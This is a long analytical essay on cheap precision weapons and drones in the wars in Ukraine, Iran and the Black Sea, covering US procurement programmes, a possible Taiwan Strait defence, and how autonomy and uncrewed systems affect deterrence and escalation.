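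In a March 2025 CSIS paper, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raises drones' success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. If the rate rises from 15 to 75 percent, a $500 drone's cost per hit falls from about $3,300 to $670. The guidance would pay for itself if it added less than $2,000 to each drone's price.

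Jajcay's figures are a rough check on Bondar's. If final guidance had saved every drone his team lost to enemy jamming, and all of those had exploded on target, the hit rate would have risen from 43 to 74 percent. Bondar's upper figure is therefore plausible, but it seems closer to a maximum than an average, because guidance cannot fix a dud warhead or help a drone that loses its link before the pilot has found a target. Her starting rate is also much lower than his, so a skilled team would gain less than her comparison suggests.

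The Hornet, a cheap American-made attack drone with a range of 150 kilometres, uses the same functions at longer distances. Russian military bloggers blamed its AI and Starlink satellite link for Ukraine's successful attacks on Russian supply roads in the spring of 2026, and complained that jamming did not work on it. They have no access to the drone's records and cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of the satellite link. In May they feared that Ukraine could fully automate the Hornet within six to 12 months, which implies that people were still doing part of the work. People still decide where to search and which targets are worth a drone, launch and repair the drones, and plan the attacks that the drones support.

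### Tanks return under drone escort

According to Lasiichuk, an infantry fighting vehicle could once bring 20 to 30 Russian soldiers close to Ukrainian positions but is now "a fairly easy target". Russian infantry therefore began to infiltrate on foot in groups of two or three. Euromaidan Press found that 60 to 70 percent of them died before reaching Ukrainian lines. Drones had made it extremely dangerous to carry troops forward in armoured vehicles, but nothing cheaper had replaced those vehicles as protected transport. The Russian advance slowed from 13.2 square kilometres a day in 2025 to 2.9 in the first four months of 2026.

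Ukraine then began to use armour again. In March 2026 its vehicles got 19 kilometres behind previously observed Russian positions near Oleksandrivka, which the Institute for the Study of War says would have been impossible a year earlier. Ukrainian forces prepared the ground for months:

1. They destroyed Russian air-defence systems and radars, so that their own drones could fly further.
2. They attacked supply roads and hunted Russian drone crews. On one day in May they targeted 117 launch positions.
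3. They shot down more of the reconnaissance and attack drones that would have found their vehicles.
4. They sent a large number of drones over a small sector. A Russian blogger counted 300 to 400 at once during an attack in February.
5. Armoured vehicles advanced while this cover lasted.

In October, Ukraine's 3rd Corps twice sent armoured vehicles on assaults behind Russian lines, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s 3rd Corps Advances 5 km Behind Russian Lines in Operation Vivaldi* (2026). The same month, Axe's *Ukraine sent a spiked tank and a Bradley into Russian drone fire* (2026) described friendly drones escorting a tank covered in anti-drone spikes. The Irish Times' *Can Ukraine beak the deadlock at the front?* (2026) reports that two Ukrainian commanders say they have found a way to advance through the kill zone with limited losses. UNN's *ЗСУ повертають танки на поле бою завдяки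 новій тактиці* (2026) credits combining drones, armour and infantry with retaking more than 200 square kilometres and 14 settlements. That is a real gain on a front that had barely moved, but Russia took as much ground every 15 days in 2025.

Russia also still uses tanks. On 13 November it sent three tanks, three infantry fighting vehicles and more than ten light vehicles towards the village of Hruzke, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Intensifies Offensive on Donbas Fortress Belt, Losing More Equipment* (2026). Axe's *As Fog Settled On The East, Russia Attacked Three Ways* (2026) reports that fog halved Ukrainian drone sorties during the attack. Ukraine still repelled it. The next day Ukraine claimed that Russia had lost 34 armoured vehicles, the highest daily total since October 2025.

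Both armies keep sending armoured vehicles into battle despite heavy losses, because drones cannot seize a village. The evidence fits Horowitz's original claim that cheap weapons complement expensive ones, although tanks now depend on drones more than drones do on tanks.

### The Black Sea

Ukraine had almost no navy left after it scuttled its only frigate in 2022, but by early 2024 it estimated that it had destroyed or disabled about a third of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Uncrewed boats did some of this damage. They are small, sit low in the water and carry explosives into a ship's hull while an operator steers by satellite link. Several boats usually attack one ship, so that later ones can hit the hole made by the first. Between the end of January and early March 2024, Ukraine reported sinking the missile corvette Ivanovets, the landing ship Tsezar Kunikov and the patrol ship Sergei Kotov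 with such boats.

Ukraine also attacked the fleet with missiles. Neptune anti-ship missiles sank the flagship, the cruiser Moskva, in April 2022. Cruise missiles hit a landing ship and a submarine in dry dock at Sevastopol in September 2023, and another landing ship at Feodosia that December. Crewed bombers launched some of these missiles. The estimate of a third therefore includes losses caused by several kinds of weapon, some of them expensive.

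Russia moved most of its larger ships east to Novorossiysk, and Ukraine reopened a shipping route for its exports without Russian consent. This is the strongest example of displacement in either war. Keeping an enemy fleet away from a coast once required warships or a strong air force, but Ukraine did much of it with boats that cost a few hundred thousand dollars each.

Ukraine's explosive boats pushed Russian warships back, but that is only one naval task. The boats cannot land troops or protect a convoy from aircraft, and Russian ships kept firing cruise missiles at Ukraine from further away. The Black Sea is also small and enclosed, and Turkey had closed the straits to warships, so Russia could not bring in replacements. A fleet in the open Pacific would be much harder to find and reach.

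### Crewed aircraft over Ukraine and Iran

Russia dropped more than 1,600 aerial bombs on Ukraine in the week of 22 to 28 November 2026, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). Most Russian aerial bombs are glide bombs, which are ordinary bombs fitted with wings and a guidance kit. Crewed aircraft release them tens of kilometres from the target, usually beyond the reach of Ukraine's short-range defences. Russian ground attacks once relied on artillery and tanks, but *Glide bomb then infiltrate. This is Russia's new way of war* (Axe, 2026) describes a method that now relies on glide bombs and infiltrating infantry.

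The weight of bombs that aircraft can deliver helps to explain why Russia still uses them for this. If every bomb weighed only 250 kilograms, one of the smaller sizes in use, the week's total would have been 400 tonnes. Russia also launched about 1,960 drones that week. At 50 kilograms each, their warheads weighed at most 98 tonnes, and Ukraine stopped 83 percent of the drones, so about 17 tonnes got through. Drones can reach cities far beyond the range of a glide bomb, but they cannot flatten a fortified position as quickly.

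Ukraine wants the same ability. In May 2026 its defence minister announced that a Ukrainian glide bomb with a 250-kilogram payload was ready for combat. Glide bombs are cheap guided weapons that an air force can use in bulk, so they meet the definition of precise mass, but they need an expensive aircraft to carry them.

The war against Iran is the strongest evidence that expensive platforms still do their main job. American and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month, or more than 400 a day, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Boot. The United States fired more than 850 Tomahawks. Even if each hit a different target, they would account for less than 7 percent of the total, so aircraft presumably struck most of the rest. No force has done anything comparable with cheap drones. Iran launched thousands of drones and did serious damage, but it could not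 stop the bombing.

Iran was easier to attack from the air, though, because Israeli strikes in 2024 and 2025 had already damaged its air defences. Russia and Ukraine each have enough surface-to-air missiles to keep the other's aircraft from flying freely over enemy territory.

The campaign also used up weapons faster than factories could replace them. The US Army fired its entire stock of Precision Strike Missiles, a new ground-launched weapon with a range of 190 miles, and rebuilding the stocks of the best missiles will take years. The bombing also failed to achieve its political aims. The Iranian government survived, kept nearly 1,000 pounds of enriched uranium, and closed the Strait of Hormuz. The shortages are a good reason to buy cheaper munitions. The political failure is a weaker one, since there is little reason to think bombing with drones would have brought down the government either.

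Boot concludes that reliance on crewed bombers, tanks and surface ships is "becoming an anachronism", but his evidence supports a narrower conclusion. Iran destroyed radars and parked aircraft that lacked cheap defences. This shows that the United States needs those defences, but not that something cheaper could have flown the aircraft's missions.

US Central Command announced at the start of the war that it had used LUCAS in combat for the first time. LUCAS is a one-way attack drone modelled on the Shahed, and it costs about $35,000. Its use shows that the richest air force in the world now sees a use for such weapons, but aircraft and expensive missiles dominated the campaign.

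### How the sceptics' arguments have held up

Antonio Calcara and colleagues argued in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (*International Security*, 2022) that air warfare is a contest between attackers trying to avoid exposure and defenders trying to detect them, and that a drone must win this contest like any other aircraft. After examining the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, they rejected the popular claims that drones favour the attacker, narrow the gap between strong and weak forces, and end close combat.

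"Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War" described a contest between hiding and finding that is easy to recognise in Ukraine, where each side hunts the other's drone crews and Russian armour waits for fog before moving. The paper was right that drones would not favour attackers, since they have mostly helped defenders there, and that they would not end close combat, since infantry still fights for every village. Its doubts that drones would help weaker forces have held up less well. The drones it studied were mostly larger and fewer than today's. Ukraine has since used millions of small ones to hold off a bigger army, and explosive boats to push back Russia's navy despite having almost no navy of its own.

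Stephen Biddle argued in *Back in the Trenches* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023) that the war in Ukraine looked much like earlier wars. He pointed out that heavy tank losses were not new, since Germany lost more tanks in 1943 than it had at the start of that year and kept using them. He thought it mattered more whether troops dispersed, took cover and combined their weapons well. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security reached a similar conclusion in *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) and doubted that small drones could replace artillery.

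Ukraine's armoured attacks in 2026 support Biddle's point about combining weapons. A speaker in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* also credits Ukraine's recent success more to better integration of drones, infantry and artillery than to improved drones. But the fighting has now changed more than the evidence from 2023 and early 2024 showed. Artillery was the main killer then, but it now does less than a third of the damage in Lasiichuk's sector. An army also has to fight quite differently when it cannot gather troops within 30 kilometres of the front than when it could hide them a few kilometres back.

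Sceptics also argue that Ukraine turned to drones because it was short of shells and could not control the air, so a country without those problems needs them less. RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* warns that over-reliance on drones has caused Ukraine serious problems and that Western forces should not copy it. The Iran campaign supports this view, since the side that controlled the air relied mostly on aircraft. Russia is harder to explain this way, because it had far more shells and aircraft than Ukraine but also expanded its drone production enormously. Shortages explain why Ukraine adopted drones so early, but a richer army would probably want many of them too.

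Dougherty (2026), in *Achieving Breakthrough*, points to recent exercises in which Ukrainian drone crews quickly defeated NATO armoured units. Exercises simplify combat a great deal, but these results make it harder to assume that an army with better tactics would have avoided Russia's tank losses.

George Dougherty doubts that drone escorts will save the tank. American planners hope that massed drone strikes will clear a path for armour, and he compares this hope to the First World War maxim that "the artillery conquers, the infantry occupies". He argues that heavier bombardment worsened that war's deadlock and that armies escaped it only by changing their vehicles. He proposes robotic units that would fly just above the ground and manoeuvre as cavalry or tanks once did, rather than only providing firepower.

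The historical comparison is less one-sided than Dougherty makes it. The Allied offensives of 1918 succeeded by combining artillery with infantry, aircraft and tanks, which is closer to what Ukraine is now attempting. Dougherty himself calls drone strikes in support of ground units a practical near-term approach, and he expects the change he wants to take a decade or more. His flying units would also have to take and hold ground, which no drone force has yet done on a large scale. Drones that could do this would fully displace the tank, but they might not be cheap.

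## What precise mass means for military competition and the risk of war

Cheap precision weapons have helped weak forces most when they only had to stop others from moving. The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, showed this in the Red Sea. Between October 2023 and March 2025, they targeted US warships more than 170 times and commercial ships 145 times, according to figures Hammes quotes. They hit no American warship but sank two merchant ships and killed four sailors. The United States spent more than $1 billion protecting the route, or about $3 million per attack.

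The Houthis showed that a movement with hardly any navy could tie down a carrier group. Hammes writes that one might say they defeated the United States, because the American bombing campaign ended while Houthi attacks went on. That gives them too much credit, since they made a shipping route dangerous but could not control it, and much of their arsenal came from Iran.

### Small states or big factories

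Horowitz's earlier book *The Diffusion of Military Power* describes how new weapons can shift power towards smaller and possibly less stable states as they spread. Ferguson's *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) cites the book as a reason to expect more conflict. The counterargument is that the side that can replace its losses fastest has the advantage in a long war, and that this favours China above all.

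*Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports that Ukraine and Russia build millions of FPV drones a year from cheap Chinese parts. China could therefore outproduce its rivals and cut off their supply of parts. It also owns more than 9,000 large merchant ships, and Hammes thinks each could carry missiles in containers.

The figures below come from Hammes and Boot.

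| Country | Drones | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | more than 4 million | planned production, 2025 |
| Ukraine | 7 million | planned production, 2026 |
| Russia | more than 4 million | planned production, 2025 |
| China | 1 million | reported order for one-way attack drones, December 2024 |
| United States | 16,000 | drones fielded, 2026 |
| United States | 300,000 | goal for 2027 |

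Planned drones may not all be delivered, and most Ukrainian and Russian drones are small models that could not cross the Taiwan Strait. A million drones with the range of a Shahed would be a much more powerful force than a million FPVs. Hammes takes the Chinese figure from a single report on a defence news site, and the size of an order does not show how many drones China could build in wartime.

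Each argument seems right about a different kind of war. An armed group can close a strait or damage an airfield with a modest stock of weapons, but to keep fighting a major power for years, it needs its own factories or a patron who has them.

### What the United States has bought

The Pentagon's first large attempt to catch up was Replicator, which the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, announced in August 2023. Its goal was to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025, but by then it had reportedly delivered hundreds. Funding was one obstacle. Horowitz, who helped to drive the programme, told Schneider in the interview *AGI and the Future of Warfare* that moving 0.05 percent of the defence budget into Replicator took more than 40 briefings to Congress.

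Its successor, the Drone Dominance Program, runs competitions called Gauntlets and orders drones from the winners. Boot gives the American goal as 300,000 drones by 2027. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) gives the programme's target as more than 200,000. The Pentagon ordered about 30,000 after the first Gauntlet and plans to buy another 60,000 after the second. Together these purchases would total about 90,000 drones, less than half the lower target.

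Deliveries have also been slow. The programme's planners wanted the first Gauntlet's winners to finish deliveries within four and a half months. More than five months after the contest, Roblin found on the programme's public tracker that they had delivered 13,440 of 22,320 drones, or 60 percent. Roblin blames a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts made outside China. American law bars the military from using Chinese ones. The planners expected this shortage and hoped large orders would persuade companies to build new factories. In July 2026 the official in charge of building up the industry acknowledged that American output was still a fraction of Ukraine's, according to Reuters' *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output* (2026).

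Joshi adds that because Ukraine is at war, it can put an explosives plant near a town or accept a drone that would fail a Western audit. The United States could relax some of these rules, but it can't match Ukraine's prices while it refuses to use the parts that make them possible.

Money is no longer the main constraint, at least in the Pentagon's budget request. The request for fiscal 2027 includes $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026). That is more than 100 times the roughly $500 million a year that Hammes complained about in 2025. Uncrewed systems would get $16.9 billion and defences against them $14.4 billion, with the rest going to logistics, software and staff. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wants about $50 billion more through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget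 measures by a simple majority.

Congress may not pass a $350 billion reconciliation bill. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that if the bill failed, the Pentagon would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect drone spending. Those cuts would mean that cheap systems replaced some expensive ones in the budget before anyone had shown that they could do the same job in battle.

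Hegseth also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. An internal memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A new unified command needs legislation. The start-up money for Hegseth's command is supposed to come from a reconciliation bill that may not pass, as Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*.

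The largest delivery so far went to the Middle East. *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026), a Pentagon announcement in Seapower Magazine, presents the shipment as a cheap alternative to expensive munitions, but more than 24,000 of the systems are defences against drones and only about 1,300 are one-way attack drones. American commanders evidently needed protection from drones more than attack drones of their own after Iran's campaign in the Gulf.

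### The Navy and the Taiwan Strait

In May 2026 Horowitz applied the argument to the US Navy, which had 291 ships against a target of 355 set by law. He wants the Navy to buy uncrewed warships, explosive boats and cheaper missiles, because conventional shipyards cannot enlarge the fleet before 2030. Congress has provided $2.1 billion for medium-sized uncrewed warships. That would pay for 84 hulls, without weapons or mission systems, at $25 million each, the price of the Defiant test ship.

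The Navy also plans to spend $1.6 billion on about 4,500 low-cost missiles by 2031, or roughly $356,000 each. Its 2027 request comes to $442,000 per missile, so the price will have to fall as production grows.

Many of the smaller systems would support Hellscape, US Indo-Pacific Command's plan to fill the Taiwan Strait with uncrewed boats, submarines and aircraft if China tries to invade. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the command's head, has said this would make the Chinese forces miserable for a month and give him time to bring up the rest of his forces. Horowitz treats the explosive boats as munitions rather than ships because the Navy would expect to lose every one it used.

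The strait suits such weapons better than a city. Joshi points out that an invasion fleet offers large targets with few civilians nearby, which makes targeting with image-recognition software easier. But the boats would have to be in place before the fighting began, within reach of Chinese missiles, and they would face heavy jamming. Horowitz concedes that earlier Navy experiments show reliability under such conditions still needs work. He would deploy the uncrewed warships in safer waters first and expand their use gradually, but that may be too slow to strengthen the fleet before 2030, as he wants.

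### Do cheap weapons deter invasion?

Hammes believes that precise mass favours the defender. An attacker has to move, and moving forces give off signals that sensors can detect. Once defenders can see a force, they can hit it with cheap weapons while their own troops stay under cover. If small countries can afford such a defence, a potential invader should expect a long and costly war and decide not to invade.

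The front in Ukraine supports the first part of this argument. Hammes notes that in late 2025 Russia was advancing by metres while suffering roughly 1,000 casualties a day. Ukraine's armoured attacks in 2026 showed that an army could still advance, but only after months of preparation.

A strong defence may not deter an attack, because deterrence depends on what leaders believe. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 expecting a quick victory, and kept attacking long after its losses were obvious. A stockpile of drones will not deter a leader who doubts that they work or thinks he can win before they matter.

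Hellscape might make China more likely to choose a blockade of Taiwan over an invasion. The cheap weapons that can stop a landing fleet can also stop cargo ships, as the Houthis and Iran have both shown. Taiwan is an island that depends on imports, so China could use the same weapons to blockade it without landing troops.

### Fixed bases and the reward for striking first

Hammes himself says the advantage of defence does not extend to airfields, headquarters and supply depots, which cannot move. A Stimson Center study he cites found that Chinese missiles could close American and Japanese air bases for up to a month at the start of a war. He thinks bombers in the United States are exposed too, because a container ship off the coast could launch cruise missiles at them.

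Hiding missiles in shipping containers can both reduce and increase the incentive to strike first. An enemy cannot easily find and destroy missiles hidden among millions of ordinary containers, so their owner can wait to use them. But hidden launchers can also get close to an enemy's aircraft without warning and destroy them on the ground. The danger is greatest when a country relies on exposed bombers and suspects that launchers are already nearby, because it then has a reason to use the bombers before it loses them.

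On 1 June 2025, Ukraine showed that such a raid could work. In an operation called Spider's Web, its security service hid 117 small drones under the roofs of wooden cabins and sent them into Russia on lorries. The roofs opened near several air bases, one of them in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine, and the drones struck parked bombers.

Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and caused $7 billion of damage. American officials estimated that the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10. Satellite images confirmed the loss of about a dozen. Even by the American estimate, Ukraine used only about 12 small drones for each aircraft it destroyed. Russia no longer builds most of those bombers.

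Some of the aircraft could carry nuclear weapons. Cheap conventional drones had therefore damaged part of a nuclear force that only a nuclear power's best weapons could once have threatened from that distance. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. It still had its missile submarines and land-based missiles, so its ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack was largely intact.

That restraint is reassuring, but it came in the fourth year of a war, after both sides had learned its limits. In a new crisis between the United States and China, a government under attack might not know whether its enemy was trying to stop conventional bombing or to disarm it before a nuclear strike. Hammes imagines China broadcasting that it was attacking only the bombers that had killed Chinese civilians. American leaders would have only minutes to decide whether to believe this, and the missiles might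 be carrying nuclear warheads.

The raid also took about 18 months to prepare, and surprise is harder a second time. Shelters, dispersed aircraft and cheap interceptors would reduce the reward for striking first, so they would improve stability more than extra bombers parked in the open would.

### Machines in place of soldiers

Ferguson, a US Army officer and historian, argues that uncrewed weapons make wars easier to start and harder to end. Leaders face less opposition at home when they risk machines rather than soldiers, and low casualties reduce the public pressure to end a war once it has begun. An enemy that cannot reach soldiers may instead attack factory workers, engineers and other civilians.

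His main recent example is Somalia, where the United States carried out at least 108 air strikes between 2017 and 2019 and killed some 800 members of the armed group al-Shabaab with little public debate. This shows that remote weapons can let a government fight a small campaign at little political risk. The example is weaker evidence about wars between states, because al-Shabaab could not strike back at the United States in kind. The war in Ukraine has involved more drones than any other and has still killed or wounded hundreds of thousands of soldiers.

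In *Wargame of Drones* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had military professionals play through versions of the same crisis in which an enemy shot down either a crewed aircraft or a drone. Players who lost a drone chose milder responses, because nobody had died and they felt less need to retaliate. Players were also more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft on risky missions.

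Something similar happened in June 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing people would have been disproportionate.

Ferguson and Lin-Greenberg can both be right, because Ferguson is mainly concerned with how often force is used and Lin-Greenberg with what follows an incident. If drones triple the number of incidents and halve the chance that each one escalates, the total risk of escalation rises by half. If they increase incidents by only 50 percent and still halve that chance, the total risk falls by a quarter. Nobody has measured these numbers for real crises. Lin-Greenberg's result applies to the loss of a drone, and a government whose soldiers die in a drone attack does not have the same reason for restraint.

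His finding raises a problem for Horowitz's uncrewed fleet. Sailors on a forward-deployed ship act as a tripwire, since killing them would probably bring the United States into a war. An enemy might sink an uncrewed ship, hoping that Washington would not retaliate. Horowitz replies that the Navy should not put sailors on vulnerable ships just to make a threat credible, and that having more American ships in more places will deter enemies by itself. The first point is persuasive on moral and military grounds, but the second assumes that an enemy will treat an attack on an empty ship as an attack on the United States.

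### Autonomy and the speed of escalation

*When Speed Kills*, Horowitz's 2019 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, examines how autonomous weapons could make crises more dangerous because they can act faster than people and can leave people with less control over the battle. A leader who fears losing a war in its first hours may strike early or let machines respond without waiting for approval. Each side may also assume the worst about the other's software because it is difficult to judge from outside.

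Commanders have good reasons to resist this pressure. A weapon that starts fights they did not choose is of little use to them, and political leaders still decide whether to go to war. In a May 2025 essay for *War on the Rocks*, Horowitz explained that US policy requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but does not require a person to approve every attack. A commander can exercise that judgement by deciding when and where to launch a weapon that then selects its own target.

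Most of the autonomy now used in precise mass seems unlikely to speed up a crisis. Horowitz suggests that one person might oversee 50 weapons that steer themselves over the last two kilometres. This reduces the number of pilots needed and defeats jamming, but it does not shorten the time a president has to think. Software that links sensors directly to launchers is a bigger concern. Ferguson warns that flawed human assumptions could spread through such networks and set off a chain of responses. The wars in Ukraine and Iran are a poor test of this danger because the governments involved had already decided to fight.

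A group of government experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons was due to report to a review conference in November 2026 on possible rules for autonomous weapons. The group works by consensus, so a single military power can block a treaty.

### General AI, quantity and quality

For about 40 years, armed forces paid more and more for each improvement in precision. Horowitz and Joshi think AI is reversing this by increasing what a weapon can do per dollar. Guidance software, for example, already helps FPV drones hit their targets. Joshi reports that an operator can learn to use it in half an hour, so an army could also replace lost pilots quickly.

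AI that is more general could also help expensive platforms. Horowitz mentions new materials that would make aircraft harder to detect by radar, and better batteries that would make laser weapons practical. Both would weaken the case for large numbers of cheap drones. But AI might also find new ways to detect submarines, the expensive platforms that are now hardest to find. RAND's *An AI Revolution in Military Affairs?* (2025) accordingly treats the contest between hiding and finding separately from the one between quantity and quality.

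Horowitz doubts that any of this will arrive in a single moment when one country achieves artificial general intelligence. He also worries that American companies could make the breakthroughs while China's armed forces adopt them sooner. The Royal Air Force does not expect an autonomous fighter to be viable before 2040. Horowitz thinks armed forces underestimate how fast AI will improve but may be right about how long they would take to build the aircraft.

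Some people fear that a country about to lose the race to general AI would attack its rival first. Horowitz says that this requires three assumptions:

1. General AI is a finish line, and crossing it brings a sudden jump in power.
2. Coming second is worthless, even for a country with nuclear weapons.
3. The attacker knows when the rival is close and what to destroy.

He finds all three doubtful. A government unsure of any one of them would have a strong reason to try to catch up instead of starting a nuclear war. Schneider replies that rivals might turn to sabotage and assassination, as Israel did against Iran's nuclear programme. That seems more plausible than a surprise attack, because a government can deny sabotage and stop it if the rival's lead proves smaller than it feared.

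*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) argues that growing investment on both sides can favour attack at first and defence later. This could apply to AI that simply lets both sides field more of what they already have. Suppose a border has 100 sectors and sealing each one takes ten drone crews. A defender with 500 crews can seal only half the border, and an attacker with 500 crews can concentrate on a gap. If both sides double their forces, the defender can seal every sector.

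The front in Ukraine has roughly followed this pattern. Russian columns drove deep into the country in 2022, but after millions of drones had been used, neither army could move freely near the front. Air bases are at an earlier stage. Many have few cheap defences, so more drones on both sides would still help the attacker. The Pentagon is only now planning to extend deliveries of its new systems beyond the Middle East to the Pacific.
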